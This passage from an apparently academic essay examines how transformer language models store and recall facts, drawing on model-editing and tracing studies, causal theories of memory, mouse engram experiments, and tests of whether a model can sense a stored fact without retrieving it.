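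Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive an activation identifying the subject and add up what they have stored about it, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting one fact

To test the proposal, they changed a fact by editing a single matrix, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix *W* of one MLP layer as a linear memory. The key *k*\* is the vector that reaches *W* at the last token of the name, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The value *v*\* is an output that would make the model give the new answer, and an optimisation procedure finds it. The edited matrix is

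*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are the keys already in use. The researchers estimate *C* from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Like a training step, the edit adds one outer product, but *C*⁻¹ turns that product away from directions that other keys use, which minimizes the total disturbance to the other facts.

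The earlier example with two facts shows the difference. Its exact weights, (1, −2), return +1 for A's key, (1, 0), and −1 for B's key, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we want A to return −1 instead. Adding −2 times A's key gives (−1, −2), which is right for A but changes B from −1 to −2.2. For these two keys, *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to B's key. Adding −2 times this vector instead gives (−1, −0.5), which returns −1 for both keys. When a matrix holds more facts than it has dimensions, *C*⁻¹ can only reduce an edit's effect on the other facts.

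Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert thousands of false facts, one at a time. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote about Curie working with "a fellow physician" but placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Over the whole test, the new answer became more probable than the true one in almost every edited prompt and in 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Editing knowledge neurons had little effect, with the new answer more probable in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

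ROME generalised best at the last token of the name and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so a full correction takes two edits. This limitation already suggested that Meng and colleagues had found something narrower than a fact, although the agreement with tracing made it natural to conclude that they had found where the model stores its facts.

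### Where tracing points and where editing works

Tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether they also agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. Editing methods usually change GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited every fact at each of nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

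The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there will work, though it should if editing replaces a fact where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

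That comparison is limited because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task built to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a corrupted name.

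Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", much as Meng and colleagues had conjectured. An edit at one layer can add enough to the running activation to override what the other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

Later work mostly supports this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up with more models in which the choice of layer again predicted editing success better than tracing did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the relationship between tracing effects and editing success depends on the model. It studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was .98 in LLaDA but only .33 in Dream, although three methods of locating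 facts in Dream agreed with each other.

Tracing also gives different results for the same fact when the prompt's wording changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring these methods, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are a few examples, not a systematic study. But the weights were the same each time, so the shift can only come from how the model used them for each prompt. Tracing therefore locates a stage of retrieval that varies with the wording.

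### Paths through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it, instead of searching for a fact's layer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 prompts each. The models answered every prompt correctly, and each answer was a single token.

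The researchers first find the layer by which the model has processed the name enough to complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They "lock" the name by copying its activations at some layer into every higher layer, so that it is not processed further. If they lock it too early, the model produces something like "The" instead of "German". The earliest layer at which locking left the answer intact averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

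They then look for layers that the name's activations can skip. To test a candidate set of layers, they pass these activations directly from each layer in the set to the next. Every layer in between receives activations from a run on a different name, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not needed. The search starts at the embedding and repeatedly makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In their illustration, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produces "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead, and from there to layer 8.

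The resulting paths averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer. They skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of cases for LLaMA and 78.6% for Qwen. A typical fact required more than one layer, but not all of them.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past the point where the answer was normally ready, it found a different sufficient path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, at 9.5 and 10.5 layers, and ended much deeper in the network, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also produced the right answer.

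Retrieval often produces several activations at different depths, which the model uses together. On the original paths, replacing the name's activation at the end of the path and everything above it with activations from the other name destroyed the answer in over 99% of cases. But when all the higher layers kept that final activation and the lower ones received activations from the other name, the model failed on 44.5% of facts in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. Even copying the final activation into every layer failed for 37.0% and 62.7%, respectively. Locking had worked because it left the lower layers unchanged, so later words in the prompt could still take information from the name at earlier stages.

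The experiment's greedy search takes the best jump at each step and can miss other combinations, so the true number of sufficient paths is probably higher. The alternative paths also depend on how the skipped layers are filled. When the researchers filled them with an earlier activation of the same name instead of one from the other name, path lengths barely changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended around layer 18 rather than 14. The most important limit is that the experiment forces the model onto the alternative paths, so Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses them in ordinary runs or whether they are leftovers from training.

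### Spread, shared, inseparable, redundant

People who say that a model's facts are "distributed" may mean any of four things, and each implies a different result when someone deletes or changes weights.

- The fact is spread over layers. Parts of it are in several layers, and losing one part damages recall.
- The fact is in shared weights. The same weights also store other facts.
- The fact is inseparable from others. Nobody can remove or change it without damaging them.
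- The fact is stored redundantly. The model has more than one sufficient store, so recall survives the loss of one.

None of these implies another. A fact could be stored across five layers in weights that no other fact uses, which would make it spread out but easy to separate. In the small matrix, facts A and B both depend on the first weight, yet the edit changed A without changing B.

Hochman and colleagues give good evidence that retrieval is spread over layers. They conclude that storage is too, but their evidence supports this less well. By their own account, a layer may be necessary because it draws part of the answer from its weights, because it prepares the name's activation for a later layer, or because it puts the answer into a form the model can use. For example, retrieving a fact stored entirely in layer 4 would still require the layers below to produce the right key.

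The case for shared weights is the strongest of the four, but it rests mostly on calculations about storage. Trained models store nearly as many facts as their size allows, and new facts interfere with old ones when their keys overlap. Studies of where facts are stored are consistent with this, since a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in each MLP layer.

The evidence suggests that stored facts can be separated from one another, at least one at a time. ROME changed single facts with little effect on similar subjects, although the same kind of edit did severe damage when applied to hundreds of facts together. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report the most striking separation. For each of 200 well-known names, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for a single neuron that responds consistently to that name. The best candidate was in the first six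 layers for 99% of the names. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. In another experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated that name's neuron at that position. A correct answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another name's neuron.

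The neuron stands for a person or place, not for any one fact about them, so this result only resembles the localist picture. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to distributed circuits. Some names share a neuron; for example, the best neuron for Japan was also the best for the Empire of Japan. The effects were much weaker in most of the other six models. Multiplying by −3 is also harsher than deletion, because it makes the neuron push the opposite way.

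When deleting a component stops a model from recalling a fact, that component may have stored the fact or only provided access to it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested storage and access separately in models with a dedicated memory module. Deleting the module's contents reduced recall almost to zero, and so did deleting the part that selects among them while leaving the contents in place.

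In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trained a search procedure to find a small set of neurons and attention heads that one fact depends on in one format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. In one of their four models, they did this for countries' official languages. Deleting the set for one fact and format lowered accuracy on it by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other countries, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8%. The procedure rewarded sets whose deletion preserved accuracy on those other questions, so the result shows that such sets exist, but not that the model is neatly divided into them. Sets for multiple-choice and verification questions were harder to isolate than sets for open questions.

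There is partial evidence that models store facts redundantly. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have more than one sufficient route, but two routes can pass through the same layers and draw on the same weights, so they need not be two copies. Recall that survives damage doesn't prove that there are copies either. In the models with a memory module, deleting a quarter of the module left recall of single facts nearly intact, but a store that adds all its facts together could also survive that loss if the right answers had enough margin. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a concept instead of a fact. It removed the circuit that four models used to tell living things from objects, and found no compact backup in any of them.

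Elhelo and colleagues found something between one store and several copies. After they deleted the set for one format, models that could reason in writing before answering recovered much of the lost accuracy. Those models also became more sensitive to deletions of the sets for other formats, which suggests that reasoning gave them another way to reach the fact. But when a model answers directly, one set can't replace another. Elhelo and colleagues also followed two models through training. In about half of the cases where a model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was generally competent in a second, it still failed on that fact in the second format.

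This complicates Hart's procedure, which treats a correct multiple-choice answer as evidence that the answer was in memory even though recall failed. This inference depends on recall and recognition using the same trace. If a model relies on partly different weights for open and multiple-choice questions, a correct choice shows that it has some trace of the fact, but not necessarily the one needed to answer the open question.

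## What could count as the trace of a fact

Researchers need criteria for what counts as the trace of a fact before they can find one in the weights. Neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed such criteria for memory traces in animals and people, and most of them carry over to transformers.

### What makes something a trace

The German biologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" for a memory trace in 1904. As the review *United states of amnesia* describes the idea, an experience makes a lasting change in particular neurons, and this engram lies dormant until reactivating those neurons brings the memory back.

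An experience can leave many lasting changes, and not all of them are memories of it. In 1966 the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed conditions for telling which changes are memories, and their account became the causal theory of memory. *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) illustrates the conditions with three cases in which a man called Roger goes to a magic show and later gives a correct account of it without remembering it.

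- After an accident wipes out his memory, Roger makes up a story that happens to match the show. The show played no part in producing the story, so remembering must require a causal link to the experience.
- Before the accident, Roger told his friend Lane about the show, and afterwards Lane tells him about it. Now there is a causal link, but it runs through Lane. The link has to run through a state inside Roger that the experience produced.
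- A hypnotist at the show makes Roger suggestible, and he later believes whatever Lane says about it. His suggestibility is a state inside him that began at the show, but it holds no information about the show. The inner state must also carry the content of the memory.

Similar cases occur with language models. A model can guess an answer correctly, or copy it from the prompt. A model that training has made too agreeable may say yes when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it would also say yes if asked the same about Sydney.

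Under Martin and Deutscher's theory, people can remember an event even when a prompt supplies every detail they could have given, as long as the trace also helps to produce the memory. They described the trace as a "structural analogue" of the event, much as the grooves of a record mirror the music. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that the theory only needs the trace to represent the event in some way and to have a causal history that distinguishes it from other traces.

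### Memories that only light brings back

Experiments on mice have tested Semon's idea directly. Researchers modify the animals so that neurons active during learning become sensitive to blue light. The researchers can later make the same neurons fire by shining light into the brain, without any natural reminder of what the animal learned.

*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports an example with infant memories, which mice lose as they grow up. Researchers gave 17-day-old mice electric shocks in a chamber and tagged the active cells in part of the hippocampus. At 63 days old, the mice froze no more than usual in a different chamber, but they froze significantly more when the light came on. Mice that had visited the first chamber without being shocked had just as many tagged cells, but the light did not make them freeze. The freezing therefore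 depended on what the mice had experienced during tagging.

Other kinds of forgetting give similar results. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice received such weak training on an object's position that they showed no memory of it a day later. When light activated the pathway from the tagged cells, the mice explored the moved object more than the unmoved one, as mice do when they remember the old position. The review *Optogenetics* describes a similar recovery in mice used to study early Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that the animals had kept the memory but could not retrieve it. Many laboratories have replicated the basic finding, according to another review, *Engram neurons*, although artificial reactivation may retrieve the memory only partially.

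In these experiments, something persisted that natural cues could not retrieve, but the light doesn't isolate the trace. It makes some cells fire, and their activity spreads through connections that learning may also have changed. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found that reactivating cells in one region produced activity in several of the regions involved in natural recall. The tagged cells may therefore give access to a much more widespread trace. The same caution applies to the neurons for individual names that Yona and colleagues found.

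### Can a distributed trace have its own history?

Many philosophers who accept the causal theory also accept that the brain stores many memories in the same connections. Robins argues that these two views are incompatible. Suppose a friend's birthday party leaves someone with a memory that links "party" with "wine", "birthday" and "restaurant". Every later party, work dinner or gallery opening changes the strength of the same links. When the person recalls that there was wine at the birthday party, the memory may be accurate, but nothing in the network shows which party it came from. The links could look the same if the person had forgotten the party and then heard about it from a friend. To distinguish remembering from relearning, the causal theory requires traces with separate histories, which blended traces lack.

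One reply, found in De Brigard's dissertation, *Reconstructing Memory*, is that traces are dispositions of neural networks to recreate the mental situation a person was in during the original experience. On this view, the brain is in a state that will produce a representation of the party when prompted, but it doesn't store that representation. Robins objects that if the disposition is a set of instructions for rebuilding the memory, it looks like a stored representation after all. If it is a set of connection strengths, later experiences will blur it as they blur any other distributed trace.

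Another reply, trace minimalism, holds that a trace only provides a causal link to the experience, and that general knowledge supplies the content when the person remembers. *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past* presents a neural-network model as a proof of principle. The view makes good sense for events, since anyone who knows what parties are like can fill in much of a particular party. It works less well for facts, because general knowledge about countries will not supply "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. A trace of that fact has to explain why the person remembers Canberra rather than Sydney.

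In *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, Sutton and O'Brien defend a position between these. They argue that traces can be distributed and still carry content and satisfy a causal theory. This position is easier to defend for facts than for events, because Robins's objection is weaker for facts. A model may have learned that Canberra is Australia's capital from any of thousands of web pages, and we don't need to know which. It matters only that the model gives the answer because it learned this fact, and not through luck or inference from other facts.

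### Five candidates in a transformer

These debates suggest four tests. A trace should persist between learning and recall. It should be separate enough from other traces that we can say which fact it belongs to. Learning should have produced it, and it should help produce the answer. Finally, it should carry content that affects which answer the model gives. Five things in a transformer might qualify.

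| Candidate | Persists? | Separate? | Causal role? | Content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change caused by particular training text | Yes, but later training can cancel its effect | Only by comparison with a model that never saw the text | Yes | Only together with the rest of the network |
| Association in one identifiable place | Yes | Yes | Rarely shown | Yes |
| Smallest set of weights whose removal abolishes the fact | Yes | Sometimes | Needed for the answer, perhaps only for access | Not shown |
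| Whole network's disposition to answer | Yes | Not in its physical basis | Doubtful | Yes |
| Retrieval product | No | Often | Helps to produce the answer | Yes |

The weight change is the closest match to the causal theory, but "the change a text caused" can mean either the update made in training on the text or the difference between the final weights with and without that update. In the small matrix described earlier, fact A pairs the key (1, 0) with +1, and fact B pairs (0.6, 0.8) with −1. If training takes one step on A and then one on B, the step on A adds (1, 0), and the weights end up at (0.04, −1.28). Without the step on A, they end up at (−0.6, −0.8). The difference is (0.64, −0.48), not (1, 0), because the step on A changed the step on B. The causal theory requires this difference, since it includes everything that learning A led to. Multiplied by A's key, it gives +0.64, so it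 still pushes the output towards the right answer.

Nobody can read this difference off the finished weights, because other training could have produced the same numbers. Finding it takes a second training run without the fact. For a fact that appears in thousands of texts, it isn't clear what to leave out, since texts that mention Canberra also teach the model many other things. The difference also has content only in combination with the rest of the model. A change that raises the score of "Canberra" in one model could do something different in a model with other embeddings.

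An association stored in one identifiable place would pass every test for a trace. But researchers have rarely shown that a model stores a fact this way, and successfully editing a fact doesn't show that it does.

The smallest set of weights whose removal abolishes a fact is easier to look for, because researchers can delete weights and see what happens. But this set may include weights that the model needs to recall the fact but that don't store it. For example, deleting the vector that gives "Canberra" its score would stop the model from giving that answer to any question. Testing other questions with the same answer would expose this case, but weights that help the model to recognise "Australia" are harder to rule out. If a fact has redundant paths, removing the set must damage all of them, though any one path might be enough for recall.

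Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, apply the neuroscientists' criteria to weights explicitly. They look for a component of the weights that affects only inputs about a chosen concept and reproduces the network's response to them. Adding the component to a blank network should install the concept, and removing it from the trained one should abolish the concept. For each weight matrix *W*, their formula for this component is

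*W*⁺ = *W* Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Here Σ⁺ is the sum of the outer products of each input vector with itself over text about the concept, Σ⁻ is the same sum over other text, and † denotes a generalised inverse. The formula keeps the part of *W* that responds to what is distinctive about the concept's inputs.

Kwon and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on facts about invented authors, then removed the component for some of these facts. They measured exact recall on a scale from 0, for a model that never saw the facts, to 1, for the model before removal. Recall fell to 0.028, while a combined measure of the model's other abilities stayed at 0.926. Removing the component only from the query, key and gate matrices worked about as well overall. The query and key matrices set the proportions in which attention blends information, and the gate matrices control how strongly MLP neurons respond.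 Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory is stored in these matrices. However, the matrices largely control which information gets through, so the removal may have blocked access to content stored elsewhere.

The small matrix shows how such a component can differ from what the model learned. If training takes one step on A and B together, *W* is (0.4, −0.8), which returns 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. The formula gives (0.4, −0.3) as A's component. Subtracting it leaves a matrix that returns 0 for A and still −0.4 for B. But the training on A contributed (1, 0). Subtracting that instead gives the matrix that training on B alone would have produced, which returns −0.6 for A and −1 for B. The formula therefore isolates A better than undoing A's training would, but it does not recover what that training contributed. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies a working component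 of the finished network and does not reconstruct what learning changed. When they put the change from fine-tuning into the formula, their overall score for removal fell from 0.818 to 0.446. They attribute the drop to errors that build up from layer to layer, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuning change contained no trace.

The network's disposition to answer correctly is the easiest candidate for outsiders to test. But saying that a model is disposed to answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital doesn't explain why it does, unless we also say what in the weights produces the disposition. A model can also have the disposition without having learned the fact. Asked for the native language of a person called Giovanni Rossi, a model can correctly guess "Italian" from the name, even if the person never appeared in the training data.

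On these tests, the best candidate is the difference that learning the fact made to the weights, provided it still helps produce the answer. This is a dispositional trace with a physical basis and a definite cause. It is not the separate item that trace-access theory assumes, which someone could find by inspecting the finished weights alone.

The product of retrieval does not count as a trace because it does not persist. When a middle layer represents "Canberra" at the last token of "Australia", that activation did not exist before the prompt. Erasing it does not erase the fact, since the next forward pass will produce it again. The same activation could also arise without a trace, from a guess or from a prompt that contains the answer. Rugg and Renoult (2025) similarly distinguish latent memory representations in the brain from active ones, which are patterns of neural activity that partly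 match the activity during the original experience. Reading an answer from a model's activations therefore shows that retrieval has at least partly succeeded, but it is evidence of a trace in the weights only if other sources of the answer are unlikely.

### Stored but not recalled

Hart's problem was that people often fail to recall answers they have in memory. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 language models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They used the models' behaviour to define both having a fact in memory and recalling it, since companies do not release the weights of many leading models.

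A fact counted as "encoded" if the model passed at least one of two tests that gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appeared. In one test the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question placed at the end. A fact counted as "known" if the model passed all four questions asked without the surrounding text. Two of these asked for the answer in different words, and two reversed the question. For example, if the fact was that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a question could ask for either the club or the band. The model responded eight times to each question and passed if more than half of its gradable responses were correct.

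GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the leading models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Even with reasoning, they failed on 11–12%. The gap between encoding and recall was larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

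Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. If a model passed each test independently with a probability of 90%, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, and this calculation can't explain why the gap is larger for obscure facts. But it shows that the 25–33% figure does not directly measure how many stored facts a model cannot reach.

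Reversed questions give another reason for caution. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when questions ran in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. Their conclusion assumes that both question formats use the same trace, which the results of Elhelo and colleagues make doubtful.

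When models designed for reasoning used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions need no chain of inference, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. They compare this to people in a tip-of-the-tongue state, who may find a missing word by thinking about related things.

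Invented facts provide a cleaner test, since a model can't have learned them anywhere else. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 such facts, for example that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The training sentences only stated the facts. During training, the models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right ones. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off well above it. The test included wrong answers, so the models could not have done well just by saying yes. Something they had learned about these facts must have survived in the weights after they could no longer recall the answers.

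Davidson and colleagues also replaced the original answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models then gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Testing only with open questions would have suggested that the old fact was gone.

### The first token as a cue

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often find the word when someone gives them its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent with 16 open models. When a model answered a factual question incorrectly, they supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They excluded one-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer. On three sets of English questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

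One objection is that the token is also a clue. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris when told it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer three kinds of evidence against it.

In about two-fifths of the errors made by two Llama models, the correct start of the answer was already among the model's likely first tokens, so the cue only had to select it. The cue corrected about half of these errors. But it also corrected 40% of the remaining errors in one model and 45% in the other. In those errors, the correct start was not among the likely first tokens, so the cue added the most information.

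Sok and colleagues also had the models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. Llama-3.1 8B answered correctly at least once on 77% of the questions where the cue could correct its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. They take this as a sign that the model had encoded the answers. This criterion is looser than the one Calderon and colleagues used, because their test of encoding did not allow reasoning. Making 16 attempts also gives a model 16 chances to guess.

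The most direct evidence comes from pairs of questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities. The researchers cued each question with the first token of its correct answer and, separately, with the first token of the other question's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability. Both cues changed the model's answer about equally often, but the continuation was more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information that favoured the right answer, beyond its type and the likelihood of its first token. That information need not have been the fact itself, because a model that contained only the information that the 1900 Olympics were in France would also continue more confidently from "P" than from the "L" of London.

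In another paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the models' activations just before the first token of the answer. They used three methods to test whether the right token could be distinguished, in the middle layers, from the answers to other questions of the same kind. In a substantial share of failures it could, although the model went on to select a different token. They then raised the right token's score to the level typical of the model's correct answers. With this change, most models selected the right token in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Evidently, a model can start the right answer without having the whole answer available. Because the three methods read activations, they detect a retrieval product.

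### A trace, or another cue that works?

In each behavioural test, a cue brings out the answer. To conclude that there is a trace, we also have to rule out other explanations of why the cue worked, which are much the same as in Roger's case. A long Wikipedia passage or a first token may narrow down the possibilities enough for the model to guess, and the model may use reasoning to derive the answer from other facts. Under Martin and Deutscher's rule for hints, a hint is compatible with remembering if a trace also contributes to the answer, but success with the hint does not show that one did.

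Failure is even harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests may have missed some of the facts they classed as not encoded, and no finite list of prompts can rule out that another prompt would work. *Schrodinger's Memory* (2024) argues that there is no memory without an input, because nobody can determine whether a memory exists until a query prompts it. That follows only if a memory is the same as its recall. The model's weights are the same before and after the query, and the mice kept something for weeks that no natural cue brought out.

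The mouse experiments had an advantage over most tests of language models, because the researchers tagged cells during learning and compared them with cells tagged when there was nothing frightening to learn. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it on an invented fact and compare it with an otherwise identical model that never saw the fact. If a cue brings out the answer only in the trained model, the cue alone cannot have supplied it, so learning the fact must have left a trace. The comparison would show this even if nobody knew which weights were responsible.

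## What "direct access" could mean

Trace-access theory requires a monitor with direct access to the trace, meaning that the monitor reads the trace itself and not something correlated with it. Psychologists could leave "reads" vague because they could observe neither the trace nor the monitor. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a transformer, so "reads" has to describe something they can test for.

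"Direct access" could mean at least four things. A monitor might detect a trace without retrieving its content. Its judgment might depend causally on the trace. It might extract the information with very little computation. Or it might get information about the trace in a way that no outside observer can. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

### Detecting a fact without retrieving it

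Hart's monitor detects that an answer is in memory without detecting what the answer is. A test for such a monitor must show that its judgment separates facts the model has stored from facts it hasn't, and that nothing in the model carries any part of the answer when the judgment forms.

The second part is close to untestable in people, because psychologists can count only the fragments that people report. In a transformer, researchers can look for the answer in the activations at the layer where the judgment appears, but an answer they don't find may still be there in a form their method can't read. They can also block the computation that produces the answer and see whether the judgment still appears, which is better evidence if the block is complete.

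The arithmetic of weights allows such a monitor. In the example with two facts, the matrix *W* responds most strongly to (0, 1), a key that nobody stored. A second matrix can do better by ignoring the values and adding up each key's outer product with itself:

*M* = *k*ₐ*k*ₐᵀ + *k*ᵦ*k*ᵦᵀ

Here *k*ₐ and *k*ᵦ are the keys of A and B. The score of a new key *x* is

*x*ᵀ*Mx* = (*k*ₐ · *x*)² + (*k*ᵦ · *x*)²

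| Key | Squared overlap with A's key | Squared overlap with B's key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), key of A | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| (0.6, 0.8), key of B | 0.36 | 1 | 1.36 |
| (0, 1), not stored | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 1, this recognition matrix sorts all three keys correctly without retrieving the two facts' values, +1 and −1, which it doesn't contain. An MLP layer could compute the same score with two neurons whose keys are *k*ₐ and *k*ᵦ, whose values are both 1, and whose activation function squares its input. The matrix *C* in the editing method ROME is also a sum of this kind, although researchers calculate it outside the model.

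The score can also be wrong. A key of length 1 halfway between the two stored keys, at about (0.89, 0.45), scores 1.6, more than either of them, because it overlaps substantially with both. Similarly, an invented name that resembles many real ones could look better known than any of them.

A bigger problem with using *M* as Hart's monitor is that A's score stays at 1.36 even when *W* no longer holds an answer for A. Changing *W* from (0.4, −0.8) to (0, −0.5) makes it return 0 for A without changing its response to B, yet A still scores as a stored key. Presenting A's key again with no answer attached would even raise the score, much as seeing 25 + 39 made people more likely to think they could retrieve the answer to 25 × 39. The score also stays at 1.36 if A's value changes from +1 to −1, but that alone might be acceptable, since a monitor that detects only the presence of an answer need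 not notice when one answer replaces another.

So *M* works without retrieving the answer, but it detects only the cue. Koriat's disk directory has a similar weakness, because it can still list a file after damage has made the contents unreadable.

### Depending on the trace

A judgment that depends on the trace should change when the trace changes and the cue stays the same. Accessibility theory also predicts this change, because fewer correct fragments come to mind when the trace is weaker. Direct access therefore also requires that the trace affect the judgment by a route that does not pass through the answer.

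Let *J*(*c*, *θ*, *r*) be the judgment, where *c* is the cue, *θ* the weights and *r* the retrieval product. Suppose researchers remove a fact, which changes the weights to *θ*′ and the retrieval product to *r*′. The total effect on the judgment is

*J*(*c*, *θ*′, *r*′) − *J*(*c*, *θ*, *r*)

To find the part that bypasses the answer, they can run the altered model on the same cue and put back the activations that carried the answer before the change, as in causal tracing:

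*J*(*c*, *θ*′, *r*) − *J*(*c*, *θ*, *r*)

Each of the psychologists' theories predicts a different pattern.

| Basis of the judgment | Fact removed | Fact removed, earlier retrieval product put back |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the cue | No change | No change |
| Partial information retrieved | Judgment falls | Judgment recovers |
| The trace itself | Judgment falls | Judgment stays low |

The recognition matrix *M* shows the pattern for familiarity, provided that "removing the fact" means changing *W*. If researchers instead retrain the system without fact A, *M* also loses a term. A's score drops to 0.36, and restoring the old answer does not raise it, so *M* now appears to have direct access. The results differ because learning A left an association in *W* and a record of the key in *M*, and only the association helps produce the answer. Retraining without a fact is a good way to show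 that learning it left a trace, but testing for direct access requires changing only what produces the answer. Methods that edit single facts aim for something closer to that.

The test has other problems. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" reveals little, because the model still has an answer stored, and a monitor that detects only the presence of an answer should respond as before. Even removing the fact may not lower a judgment based on partial information if wrong answers come up in its place. An edit in an early layer may also change how the model represents "Australia", so that the same cue affects later layers differently.

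Restoring the retrieval product is also difficult. Hochman and colleagues found that models often use several activations of a name together, from different depths. If researchers restore only some of them, the judgment may stay low because part of the answer is still missing. That result would look like trace access and so favour Hart.

Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiment was roughly the first half of this test. They strengthened people's memory of the answers without changing the cues, and on the whole the judgments didn't rise. If the judgments had risen, the reason would have been unclear, because nobody can alter the trace while holding the fragments in a person's mind fixed.

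### Reading with little computation

Information can also count as directly accessible if it takes little work to extract. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that this is what it means to represent something explicitly. "The cube root of 125" and "5" both refer to the number five, but a reader has to calculate to get the number from the first expression. The work required depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the cubes has less to do.

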